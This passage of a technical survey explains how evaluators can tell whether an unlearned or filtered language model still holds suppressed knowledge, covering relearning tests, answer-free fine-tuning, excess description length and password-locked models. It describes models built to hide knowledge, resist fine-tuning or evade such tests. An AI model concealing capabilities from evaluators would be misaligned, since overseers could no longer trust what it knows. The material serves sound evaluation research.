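Experimenters who use relearning speed should at least measure loss on unseen text and accuracy on questions without answer options in every run. If the loss reaches the target but the answers don't improve, the fine-tuning has mostly taught a style of writing. It also helps to fine-tune the unfiltered baseline on the same text. The baseline will get better at journal articles too, so the gap between the two models after equal fine-tuning is a better measure of missing medical knowledge than the gap to the baseline before fine-tuning.

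Measuring relearning speed at several target levels makes the result less likely to depend on a lucky choice of target. The experimenter can count the tokens a model needs to get halfway to the baseline, all the way, and somewhat beyond. If a suppressed model relearns faster than a never-learned one at only one of these levels, that is weak evidence that relearning speed detects hidden knowledge.

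Before testing any suspect, the evaluator should run the test on the never-learned models as if they were suspects. Glarou and Jaggi's four models with 1.03 billion parameters needed between 0.10 and 2.09 million tokens in the relearning test, although none had learned medicine from ordinary pretraining. If a suppressed model of that size needed 0.3 million tokens, its relearning ratio would be 3 against document filtering, 1.3 against token removal and 0.14 against gradient ascent during pretraining. A cutoff is safe only if it correctly classifies every never-learned model against every reference the evaluator might use. Here, the cutoff would have to be below 0.05.

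The search for each model's learning rate has to be wide enough that the best rate isn't at the edge of the range. The optimizer also matters. When Glarou and Jaggi pretrained and fine-tuned a document-filtered model of 113 million parameters with a common older optimizer, it needed 0.27 million tokens, twice as many as with the newer optimizer they used in their main experiments. If a model's builder may have trained it to resist fine-tuning, this search is the main protection against a false negative, and it should include set-ups that the builder is unlikely to have simulated.

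To find out whether a model learns medicine slowly because it is damaged, the experimenter can fine-tune it on something else it never learned, such as a language missing from the corpus. A damaged model should learn that slowly too. If the model is slow only at medicine, the cause is specific to medicine, though it could be either ignorance or resistance.

Testing one model size isn't enough, because how the ratios change with scale depends on the method. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, the ratio for RMU is about 1.4 at every size, while the ratio for gradient ascent during pretraining rises from 3 to 20 as the models get larger. Tests on only the smallest models would have made the two methods look fairly similar. The largest models also had slightly different settings (gentler gradient ascent and a stricter token filter), so the last step of that trend doesn't cleanly measure the effect of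 scale.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat whole runs, including those of the reference, and check the loss often enough to see a difference. When a model reaches the target in two or three steps, even checking after every step can turn a small difference between models into a ratio of 1.5. Smaller steps would help, as would more than one pretraining run for each kind of model. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each of theirs once, and most others will do the same because pretraining is expensive.

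## Tests that keep the answers out of the fine-tuning data

In a relearning test, evaluators fine-tune a model on text about the missing subject, which always teaches it some of the knowledge they are looking for. They can avoid most of this problem by fine-tuning on text that contains none of the answers. Suppose a model answers more questions about kidneys correctly after fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles about railways. The articles can't have taught it about kidneys, so the knowledge must already have been in its parameters. On such a test, a suppressed model should improve and a never-learned model should not.

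Fine-tuning on railway articles probably helps because suppression is a small amount of training on top of a very large amount of pretraining. Any further training changes the parameters again, and nothing in the articles trains the model to keep the suppression, so it wears off.

Fine-tuning can also raise an exam score without teaching the model new facts or recovering old ones, for example by repairing damage to its general ability or giving it practice with multiple-choice questions. These tests therefore still need a never-learned model as a control, and only some of the published experiments had one.

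### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on both kinds of model. They fine-tuned the *Deep Ignorance* models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for more than 10,000 steps, with the settings they had used for the biology papers. The circuit-broken models soon regained their scores on the biology exam, but the filtered models' scores didn't change.

WikiText probably didn't teach the answers, even though Wikipedia has articles on biology, because the filtered models were fine-tuned on the same articles and gained nothing. All the models have the same design and length of pretraining, so this is the best evidence so far that a test with no answers in its fine-tuning data can correctly classify both never-learned and suppressed models. However, it covers only one family of suppression methods and an exam on which even the unfiltered baseline scored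 just 43%.

Other unlearning methods seem to wear off in the same way. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the models' earlier performance. They also report that putting five worked examples in the prompt, or rephrasing the question, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. A rise that large requires a starting score below 10%. A model that lacked the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, so a model scoring below 10% is either not choosing an option or steering away from the right one.

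Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how much unrelated text it takes to restore a model's accuracy on text it has unlearned. They used gradient ascent to remove a set of scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in 100 successive rounds, which reduced its accuracy on that text from 78.9% to 0. They then fine-tuned the model on the removed text, on similar text that it was supposed to keep, or on unrelated text. The table gives its accuracy on the removed text afterwards, in per cent, and the amount of fine-tuning data relative to the amount of removed text.

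| Amount of fine-tuning data | Removed text | Similar text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored most of the accuracy, but only when the amount of text was large. An evaluator who had stopped at 10% would have seen no recovery and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Prompting with rephrased inputs, a jailbreak prefix or five worked examples left accuracy at 0.03% or lower in every case.

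It is harder to tell what the model recovered. Gradient ascent had damaged its general abilities. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the text the model should have kept fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Much of the recovery may therefore be in ordinary English and programming ability, which would help a model predict abstracts and code it had never seen. Xu and colleagues didn't put a never-learned model through the same fine-tuning, so nobody knows how close it would have come to 65.7%.

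### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning on unrelated text may not affect the part of the model that suppresses the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a more targeted test. They unlearn a large set of facts, fine-tune the model on some of them, and test it on the others. If unlearning trained the model to suppress such facts in general, fine-tuning it to state some of them should also restore the rest. For example, the evaluator might fine-tune the model on the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and then ask when Pac-Man came out, which the first fact gives no clue to. A suppressed model should regain its accuracy on the held-out questions, while a never-learned model should stay at chance.

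Behind the test is an exact definition of removal. Let *θ* be the model's parameters before unlearning, *U*(*θ*) the parameters afterwards, and *Y* the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the parameters after unlearning should look no different. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so accuracy on the held-out facts stands in for it.

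Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, split each into five groups of 157, fine-tuned on four groups and tested on the fifth. They applied RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, and considered only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. The unlearning used plain sentences and the later fine-tuning used exam questions, so the two stages had different formats. They measured the result as

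$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the held-out questions. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Unlearning harder didn't help much either. When they pushed RMU so far that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, the model still regained high accuracy on the held-out facts.

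A model can have a recovery rate above zero just by guessing. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that guesses gets 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 70%, which is about 82% of the way from guessing to the original score.

### How independent the facts are

The test is valid only if the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts. Deeb and Roger ensured this differently for each set. In one set, each question asks for the year of a 20th-century event. For another, they sorted the 58 subjects of a general-knowledge exam into ten categories with little in common, and trained and tested on different categories. They cut a third set, on biology and computer security, from 3,260 questions to 785 by dropping questions that test a skill and questions worded too similarly to another, then checking by hand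 some pairs that had barely passed the similarity check.

The fourth set consists of made-up people with random years of birth, which the experimenters first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Here they could run a proper control by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but the sampling error is up to 5.5 points and picking the best of several runs raises the figure. So the birthdays do seem independent of one another.

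The three sets that the model learned in pretraining have no such control, since nobody has a version of Llama 3 trained without 20th-century history. Their independence depends on how the experimenters built them. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released could supply a control for the biology questions.

A small flaw in a data set can change a test's result. In an early version of the experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning recovered the unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer asked about the duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and fine-tuning could no longer recover most of the birthdays after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why the duplicates mattered, since their birthdays were different and didn't give away the answers.

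With the corrected birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate is close to what guessing would give. The same methods had failed to remove facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that the planted birthdays were part of the kind of thin wrapper that Jain and colleagues described. For building calibration cases, planting facts by fine-tuning and then unlearning them takes far fewer resources than working with pretraining, but some of the resulting "suppressed" models may have lost the facts for good.

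### Sentence form and topic

Researchers first supposed that fine-tuning text brings back unlearned knowledge because it is on a related topic. Hu and colleagues reached that conclusion in 2025 after comparing three kinds of text. To bring back knowledge of Harry Potter, they used passages about Harry, general text about wizards, and "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like filler. More knowledge came back when the text was closer to the topic.

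Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the comparison. Hu and colleagues had trained for a fixed number of passes over three texts of different lengths, so the longer texts gave the model more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for each text and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even Lorem ipsum recovered about as much as the other two texts. Lorem ipsum contains no facts, which makes it a very clean version of the unrelated-text test.

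They then tested whether the form of the sentences matters. Their data set, TOFU, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that had learned all of them, made it unlearn ten authors, and asked it for those authors' full names. One fine-tuning set had other questions about the same ten authors, such as what genre they write in. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. To measure how alike two sentences are, Yoon and colleagues used

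$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other and |*s*| is the length of a text in characters. "Kidney" and "kidneys" differ by one character out of seven, so their similarity is 0.86. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the questions about the same authors had 0.23.

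The table shows the percentage of the names recovered in one set of runs. The last column is for a reference model that had learned the other 190 authors but not the ten.

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned model, same authors, other questions | Unlearned model, other authors, same question | Reference model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

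The reference model's zeros make the result usable as a calibration test. Fine-tuning on similar sentences didn't teach a never-learned model the names, so the 80% must come from what the unlearned model still knew. The measure is also strict, because an answer counts only if the full name is exactly right. The questions about the same authors mention their names, and sometimes their birthplaces, but the reference model never gave a name when asked.

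Yoon and colleagues think that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrases around an answer. Every answer in the test set begins with something like "The full name of the author is", and during unlearning the loss on such phrases rose more than the loss on the names. When they supplied the opening words, the model completed the sentence with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the phrase, and the model then gives the name.

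The pattern also held for knowledge from pretraining. Trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo's birthday, restored a model's answers about Harry Potter. Passages about Harry Potter did little, although they contained answers to five of the ten test questions. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the key terms in a review article about an enzyme that regulates blood pressure with nonsense, so that the enzyme acted on a "meadow lattice". After about 24 steps on this text, the model answered questions about the enzyme nearly as well as before unlearning. This is weaker evidence for the effect of sentence patterns, because the text kept the enzyme's name and so also shared a topic with the questions. Neither experiment included a never-learned model.

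Answer-free tests will probably detect refusal training more easily than gradient ascent or NPO. On questions about the invented authors, models that had learned to refuse recovered almost completely within a few steps, while models suppressed with the other two methods recovered less.

An evaluator whose neutral text is only encyclopedia articles could therefore miss knowledge that a few dozen questions in the right form would bring out. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of format in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They took one model that had unlearned biology from exam questions and another that had unlearned it from articles, and fine-tuned each on both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used in unlearning, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't know which format the developer used.

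### When the test supplies the answers after all

Similar sentences did nothing for the reference model in the names experiment, but Feng and colleagues found the opposite with the same invented authors. They turned the material into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and used Phi-1.5, which was released before anyone had invented the authors and so can't have learned anything about them. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The independent-facts test would wrongly count this rise as evidence of hidden knowledge.

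They blame spurious correlations in the data, perhaps like the one that lets a model do well on the biology exam by picking the longest answer. A model can't identify a full name that way, which probably explains why the two experiments disagree. These tests therefore need the same precautions as relearning tests, namely hidden answer options and a trial run on never-learned models.

Prompts can bring in information as well. Some evaluators search by computer for a string of tokens that, placed before every question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues worked out how much such a string could hold. One earlier study had used 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which gives

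$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

With this string, the model had scored nearly 55% on an exam of just under 1,300 four-option questions. Storing the answers to 55% of those questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could have held them. Even fewer bits would be enough, since guessing gets some answers right.

The string had room for the answers but may not have contained them. The search had used fewer than ten questions, which can't reveal the answers to the other thousand or more. However, this kind of search also steers the unlearned model's internal activity towards that of the original model, which knows the answers, so information could leak that way. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the exam until it had memorised the answers, then searched for a string on that model using seven questions.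 When they put the string in front of the questions for the same Llama model without the exam training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They take this as a sign that the string carried knowledge into the model. The string could also have drawn out knowledge the small model already had, because its developers had pretrained it on ordinary text that included biology. Testing a filtered model would settle the question, and O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test. They searched for a string on their filtered models using 32 questions, without using a better-informed model. The filtered models largely resisted the string, especially when the answer options were hidden. A search that never uses a model that knows the answers is probably fairly safe when the options are hidden.

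A prompt can make ignorance look like hidden knowledge. The clearest example is the open-book experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, where adding an abstract to the prompt raised the filtered models' scores from near chance almost to the baseline. Someone who saw only those two scores would probably conclude that the models had known the subject all along, when they had just read the answer in the prompt.

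Testers can mistake information supplied in the prompt for knowledge the model already had. This is easy to avoid when the prompt contains an abstract, but harder when it contains a lot of background material or worked examples that mention a useful fact in passing. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, the filtered models did better than the circuit-broken ones, so a test based on the final score would have ranked the two kinds in the wrong order. With the answer options shown, the filtered models had also started higher. Combining fine-tuning with the abstract also failed to distinguish the models, because every model could then answer, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking.

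### What a negative result means

If fine-tuning raises a model's score while a never-learned control stays flat, that is good evidence of hidden knowledge. The result is much harder to interpret when the score doesn't rise, because the knowledge may be gone, may never have been there, or may be hidden in a way that the fine-tuning didn't disturb.

Xu and colleagues came across such a case. They combined gradient ascent with a method called WAGLE, which changes only the parameters that matter most for the unwanted text, and then fine-tuned three models on unrelated data:

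| Model | Accuracy before unlearning | After unlearning | After unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 78.9 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 48.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.4 | 42.6 | 49.8 |

They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is the right qualifier because the other models show that unrelated text is a weak probe that sometimes works only in large amounts. Finding out whether the knowledge was gone would require fine-tuning these models on the removed text and comparing how fast they relearn it with how fast a never-learned model learns it.

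The same doubt applies to a remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose. Before unlearning, they rewrote the questions about the ten authors in many forms, so that suppressing one stock phrase wouldn't be enough. After enough unlearning steps, fine-tuning on similar sentences no longer brought the names back, and neither did supplying the opening words of the answer. The names may be gone, or the researchers may have removed the one weakness that their test relies on.

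Deeb and Roger describe how their test could fail. Fine-tuning on some facts helps recover others only if the model suppresses them all in the same way. If it suppressed each fact separately, for instance in a different layer, fine-tuning on some would not recover the rest, and the model would look as if it had never learned them.

To see how serious this is, they built a model that hides individual facts. They taught it the invented birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it got 98% right. Then they froze the first half and trained the second half to get some people's birthdays wrong but others' right. The layers that had learned the birthdays never changed during the unlearning, so the knowledge was still there. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, against 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to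 83%.

That is encouraging, and the model is a useful calibration case because its label doesn't depend on how fast it relearns. But the experimenters needed many attempts to make the model hide the birthdays, and they say the result may not carry over to more natural cases. A model deliberately designed to withstand this test might hide its knowledge better. The experimenters did try RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning by adding noise to a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. Their test recovered the knowledge, after a wider search over learning rates and training lengths than they had needed elsewhere.

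A negative result is therefore about as informative as the test's record on models that hide knowledge at least as deeply as the suspect model might. There may be no test of this type for skills. Learning some people's birthdays doesn't teach someone other people's, but practising half of the exercises in a programming course makes them better at the other half, whether or not they could program before.

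## Tests that count how much fine-tuning had to supply

When answer-free fine-tuning leaves a score flat, the evaluator learns little. Another approach includes the answers in the fine-tuning data and measures how much the model had to take from them. A model with suppressed medical knowledge should need little more than a hint, while a never-learned model has to get that knowledge from the data. Counting the tokens needed to relearn is a rough way to measure this, because a sentence the model could already have completed counts as much as a sentence of the same length full of new facts. In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed counting bits instead, using a measure they call excess description length (EDL).

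### What the measure adds up

If a model assigns probability *p* to the right answer to a question, its loss on that question is −log₂ *p* bits. A code built from the model's predictions needs the same number of bits to transmit the answer, which is almost none when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* falls.

To compute EDL, the experimenter takes *n* questions with their answers and goes through them in order. Before the model trains on a question, the experimenter records its loss on the right answer. Then the model trains on that question, and the slightly changed model gets the next one. The sum of these losses is the cost of the whole set of answers. After training, which may include further passes through the same questions, the experimenter measures the final model's average loss on fresh questions of the same kind and subtracts it *n* times:

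$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's loss on answer *i* after training on the *i* − 1 answers before it, and *L*_test is the final model's average loss on the fresh questions.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. They start with identical copies of the model and agree on every training detail. Alice has the questions and the answers, but Bob has only the questions. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it. Bob decodes it with his copy, and both train on it, so the copies stay identical. After they repeat this for every answer, Bob has Alice's fine-tuned model, although she never sent him any of its billions of parameters. The first term of the formula is the number of bits she sent. The second is the number of bits the final model would need to encode *n*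 new answers. The difference is the information that went into the parameters and helps with questions outside the training set.

An older measure, surplus description length (Whitney et al., 2021), subtracts the best loss that any setting of the parameters could reach. Nobody knows that loss for a real language model, so EDL subtracts the loss the model actually reached. Experimenters can check EDL by shuffling the answers so that they have nothing to do with the questions. Training then can't make the model better at fresh questions, so EDL should come out near zero however long the training lasts.

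### Two models and 100 questions

In an invented example, a suppressed model and a never-learned model are fine-tuned on the same 100 four-option medical questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question. The suppressed model guesses on the first five questions, then recovers its knowledge, and its loss falls to 0.3 bits on each of the other 95. The never-learned model improves steadily.

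| | Suppressed model | Never-learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss during the run | 2 bits for 5 questions, then 0.3 | Falls steadily from 2 to 1.6 |
| Sum over 100 questions | 38.5 bits | About 180 bits |
| Final test loss, times 100 | 30 bits | 160 bits |
| Absorbed (EDL) | 8.5 bits | About 20 bits |
| Gain per question | 1.7 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Absorbed bits divided by gain | 5 | 50 |

The suppressed model absorbed fewer bits from fine-tuning than the never-learned model, yet improved more. Donoway and colleagues generally expect a model to absorb few bits relative to its improvement when fine-tuning elicits a capability, and many when it teaches one.

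The last row of the table divides bits by bits per question, which gives a number of questions. For the suppressed model, this is the five questions it spent guessing. For a model whose loss falls in a straight line over the whole run, it is always half the number of questions in the run, whether the loss falls by 0.4 bits or by 1.6. The 50 in the table therefore shows only that the model was still learning when the questions ran out. With 1,000 questions and a steady fall, it would be 500, so readers need to know how many questions the run used to interpret the ratio.

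The absorbed bits alone would be a worse guide than the ratio. Suppose the builder had suppressed the model by training it on wrong answers, so that it starts at 8 bits a question instead of 2. If it recovers after five questions, it absorbs 5 × 7.7 = 38.5 bits, nearly twice as much as the never-learned model, but the ratio is still 5. Most of those bits undo the suppression.

### When the subject is a long list of facts

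Medicine consists of a great many separate facts, and learning one often doesn't help with the next. Donoway and colleagues model this with the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a complete set. Each question is about one of *K* facts, chosen at random. The model knows a fact once it has trained on a question about it, and from then on it saves *Δ* bits on every question about that fact. The expected value after *n* questions is

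$$\text{EDL} \approx \Delta\left[K\left(1-e^{-n/K}\right) - n\,e^{-n/K}\right]$$

The table gives the values a never-learned model would have with 100 facts and a saving of 2 bits. The last column is for the suppressed model from the example above, which always absorbs 8.5 bits, gains 1.7 and has a ratio of 5.

| Questions | Never-learned: absorbed bits | Never-learned: gain per question | Never-learned: ratio | Never-learned: absorbed bits per question | Suppressed: absorbed bits per question |
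|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.79 | 23 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 53 | 1.26 | 42 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 119 | 1.73 | 69 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.00 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

At 200 questions, the two models have gained about the same, so their exam scores would be close, but the never-learned model has absorbed 14 times as many bits for that gain. The measure is most useful here because the final scores can't separate the models.

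At ten questions, both ratios are 5. The never-learned model has seen too little to learn much, and the ratio at that point does not reveal hidden knowledge. The gain does, because the suppressed model has improved by 1.7 bits per question and the never-learned model by only 0.19.

The last two columns show what Donoway and colleagues call the signatures of elicitation and teaching. In elicitation, absorbed bits per question fall from the start, because every question after the first few is redundant. In teaching, they rise first, because more of each new question's information carries over to fresh questions as the model collects facts. In the formula, the peak comes at about 1.8 questions per fact, when the model has met about 83% of the facts. In their main text, Donoway and colleagues place the peak near full coverage, which would take about 460 questions for 100 facts. To detect the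 rise, an experimenter should therefore use several set sizes below two questions per fact. An experiment that started at 1,000 questions would show a falling curve for both models.

All this assumes that the fresh questions are about the same facts as the training questions. If they are about independent facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test, the never-learned model absorbs nothing that helps it answer them and gains nothing, so its ratio is zero divided by zero. In that design, the gain is enough to distinguish a never-learned model from a suppressed one, and counting the bits adds little.

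### One example that settles the rule

Donoway and colleagues also describe a learner that starts with several possible rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. A suppressed model may be in this position. Suppose it has eight ways of responding to a medical question, such as refusing, picking a wrong option or answering correctly, and gives each the same probability. The loss on an example with a correct answer is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If training on that example rules out the other seven responses, the loss also drops on every later question, so 3 bits are enough to bring back everything the model knows about medicine.

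This can happen even if the answer is only "yes" or "no". An answer that had a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits to encode, no matter how many other answers were possible. Donoway and colleagues also write that the mutual information between the answer and the rule can be large although the answer's entropy (its average uncertainty) is small, which can't be right because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either quantity. The mistake doesn't affect EDL, which adds up the actual code lengths.

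A few examples can also teach an ignorant model a rule for guessing answers. On an exam where the longest option is often right, such as the biology exam before its clean-up, a filtered model could learn from a few examples to choose the longest option. Its score would rise a lot from a few bits of information, just as a suppressed model's would. The questions therefore need the same clean-up as for any other elicitation test.

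### When the model learns the answer format first

The format of the answers causes a similar error. Suppose each training answer reads "The answer is B", and the experimenter counts the loss on the whole sentence. Both models have to learn this phrasing, which adds, say, 10 bits of loss on each of the first three questions and none after that. In the example with 100 questions, this adds 30 absorbed bits and a gain of 10 bits to both columns. The never-learned model's ratio drops from 50 to 50/10.4, or 4.8, and the suppressed model's drops from 5 to 3.3. An evaluator with a cutoff of 10 would now conclude that both models had hidden medical knowledge, even though the never-learned model had quickly learned only the phrasing.

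Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, here the letter B, or teaching the format beforehand. They note that learning the format can also distort the signature. In a teaching run, absorbed bits per question first fall while the model learns the format, and rise only later, when it starts learning the subject. A short run would show only the fall, which is supposed to indicate elicitation.

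Running text, such as medical articles, has no single answer letter to score. EDL would count every token, including those that reflect the style of journal articles, so it would have the same problem that let Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models catch up on research articles without getting better at medical questions.

### How the training procedure changes the count

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data. Donoway and colleagues consider this reasonable because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. They advise experimenters to hold the procedure fixed or vary it deliberately. For the two reference models, small changes to the procedure can reverse the result.

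If the learning rate is too low, the suppressed model might need 50 questions to recover instead of 5. It would then absorb 50 × 1.7 = 85 bits, and its ratio would be 50, the same as the never-learned model's. As in a relearning test, the experimenter should therefore search over learning rates separately for each model, and report the lowest ratio for each.

The batch size limits how low the ratio can go. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the parameters after a batch of questions, so every question in the first batch needs its full number of bits. With batches of 32, the suppressed model needs 2 bits for each of at least 32 questions, so it absorbs at least 54 bits and its ratio can't fall below 32, even if a single adjustment restores all its knowledge. A test that relies on very fast recovery therefore needs very small batches.

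Further passes through the data also raise the absorbed information, because they lower the final test loss without changing the first term. If a second pass lowers the never-learned model's test loss from 1.6 to 1.4 bits, its absorbed information doubles from 20 to 40 bits and its ratio rises to 67.

The measurement is also noisy, because the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by *n*. If the losses on single questions vary by about 1 bit, a test set of 100 questions gives the average to within about 0.1 bits. With *n* = 100, that error becomes about 10 bits, more than the 8.5 bits the suppressed model absorbed. The order of the training questions adds more variation, so Donoway and colleagues suggest averaging over orders and reporting the spread.

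Another code might avoid the subtraction. The sum of losses is large partly because it encodes the exact answers, including details that no model could predict. In *Requential Coding*, a teacher model instead picks training samples from those the student model generates, and the code records only the picks. Recording them takes bits only where the two models disagree, so the code's length doesn't depend on how unpredictable the data are. An evaluator could use the suspect model as the student and a fine-tuned copy of it as the teacher.

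### Trying it on existing models

If EDL works as an elicitation test, the suppressed model must absorb clearly fewer bits than the never-learned model for the same gain, when each is trained with its best set-up. As the training set grows from its smallest size, the bits absorbed per question should fall throughout for the suppressed model but rise at first for the never-learned one. A filtered model with circuit breaking added should be grouped with the never-learned model, because fine-tuning would repair the damage from circuit breaking without recovering any knowledge.

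The *Deep Ignorance* models include all three kinds, but their exam is poorly suited to this test. The unfiltered baseline knew roughly a quarter of the answers, so recovering all of them would lower the average loss by at most about 0.5 bits a question. A circuit-broken copy that recovered within five questions would absorb only about 2.4 bits. The cleaned exam has 868 questions, which leaves an error of about 0.03 bits in the test loss, or 3 bits after multiplication by 100. That error is larger than the 2.4 bits being measured. With 10,000 test questions, it would shrink to less than 1 bit. Using only ten training questions would also shrink it, but ten are too few to distinguish the models by the ratio.

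### The experiments in "Bits That Count"

*Bits That Count*, the companion study presented at ICML in 2026, applied EDL to real models. Donoway and colleagues list Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks were arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

In the elicitation cases, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. As the data set grew, absorbed bits per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. Shuffling the answers reduced EDL to almost zero.

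The researchers' firmest evidence for which cases were elicitation comes from an intervention. They taught a model multiplication written with the operator sign, then measured how much information it absorbed on a target task that it would otherwise have had to learn. The earlier training lowered the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and turned the rising curve into a falling one. They knew the model had the skill because they had taught it themselves.

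The label is less certain for the ready-made models. Nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows exactly what text Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were trained on, so calling reading comprehension "elicited" is presumably based either on what such models can be expected to know or on the EDL curve itself. If it is based on the curve, the curve can't also be evidence that the test works.

The list contains no model trained on a corpus with a subject filtered out, and no model that had undergone unlearning. TinyStories-1B comes closest to a never-learned model. Judging by its name, it was trained on simple children's stories, which would have taught it little arithmetic. But the rest of its training data would also differ from Llama 3's in almost every way, so a difference between the two models couldn't be attributed to arithmetic alone.

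The model with the earlier lesson isn't a suppressed model either, because nobody had trained it to hide anything. It multiplied openly in one notation and had to apply that skill to another task. The experiment shows that EDL responds to prior knowledge, which a calibration also needs, but it doesn't show that EDL can find knowledge hidden by a refusal or scrambled activations. The earlier lesson was also given by recent fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts planted by fine-tuning can behave differently from facts learned in pretraining.

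Password-locked models provide some evidence about suppressed capabilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments in which fine-tuning on eight examples restored most of a locked model's performance on a set of mathematics problems. A broad multiple-choice exam took more examples. This makes sense because a worked solution runs to dozens or hundreds of tokens, while the letter of a four-option answer gives a guessing model 2 bits. The exam might therefore not need more bits than the mathematics problems, even though it needs more examples. Fine-tuning a model that had never learned mathematics on the same eight solutions would show how much of the recovered performance they could have taught.

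No fixed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured a related quantity, the length of the program needed to bring a model to a given score. The researchers tested two open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in three states: with random parameters, after pretraining, and after the developers' later fine-tuning. On school mathematics and instruction following, the models with random parameters stayed far behind. The pretrained models could do well, but a program of 100,000 bits still left them far below their best. After the later fine-tuning, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement. The researchers interpret this as fine-tuning making what pretraining had taught easier to access. If they are right, eliciting a skill that is largely present can take more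 than 100,000 bits. A suppressed model's count would then be informative only when compared with a never-learned model's count on the same task. The models with random parameters can't provide that comparison because they can't read the questions.

### Training only a handful of parameters

An experimenter can also limit what fine-tuning can supply by letting it adjust only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) did this with randomly chosen parameters. As in weak-to-strong work, it measured the share of a gap recovered, in this case the gap between the score before fine-tuning and the score after full fine-tuning.

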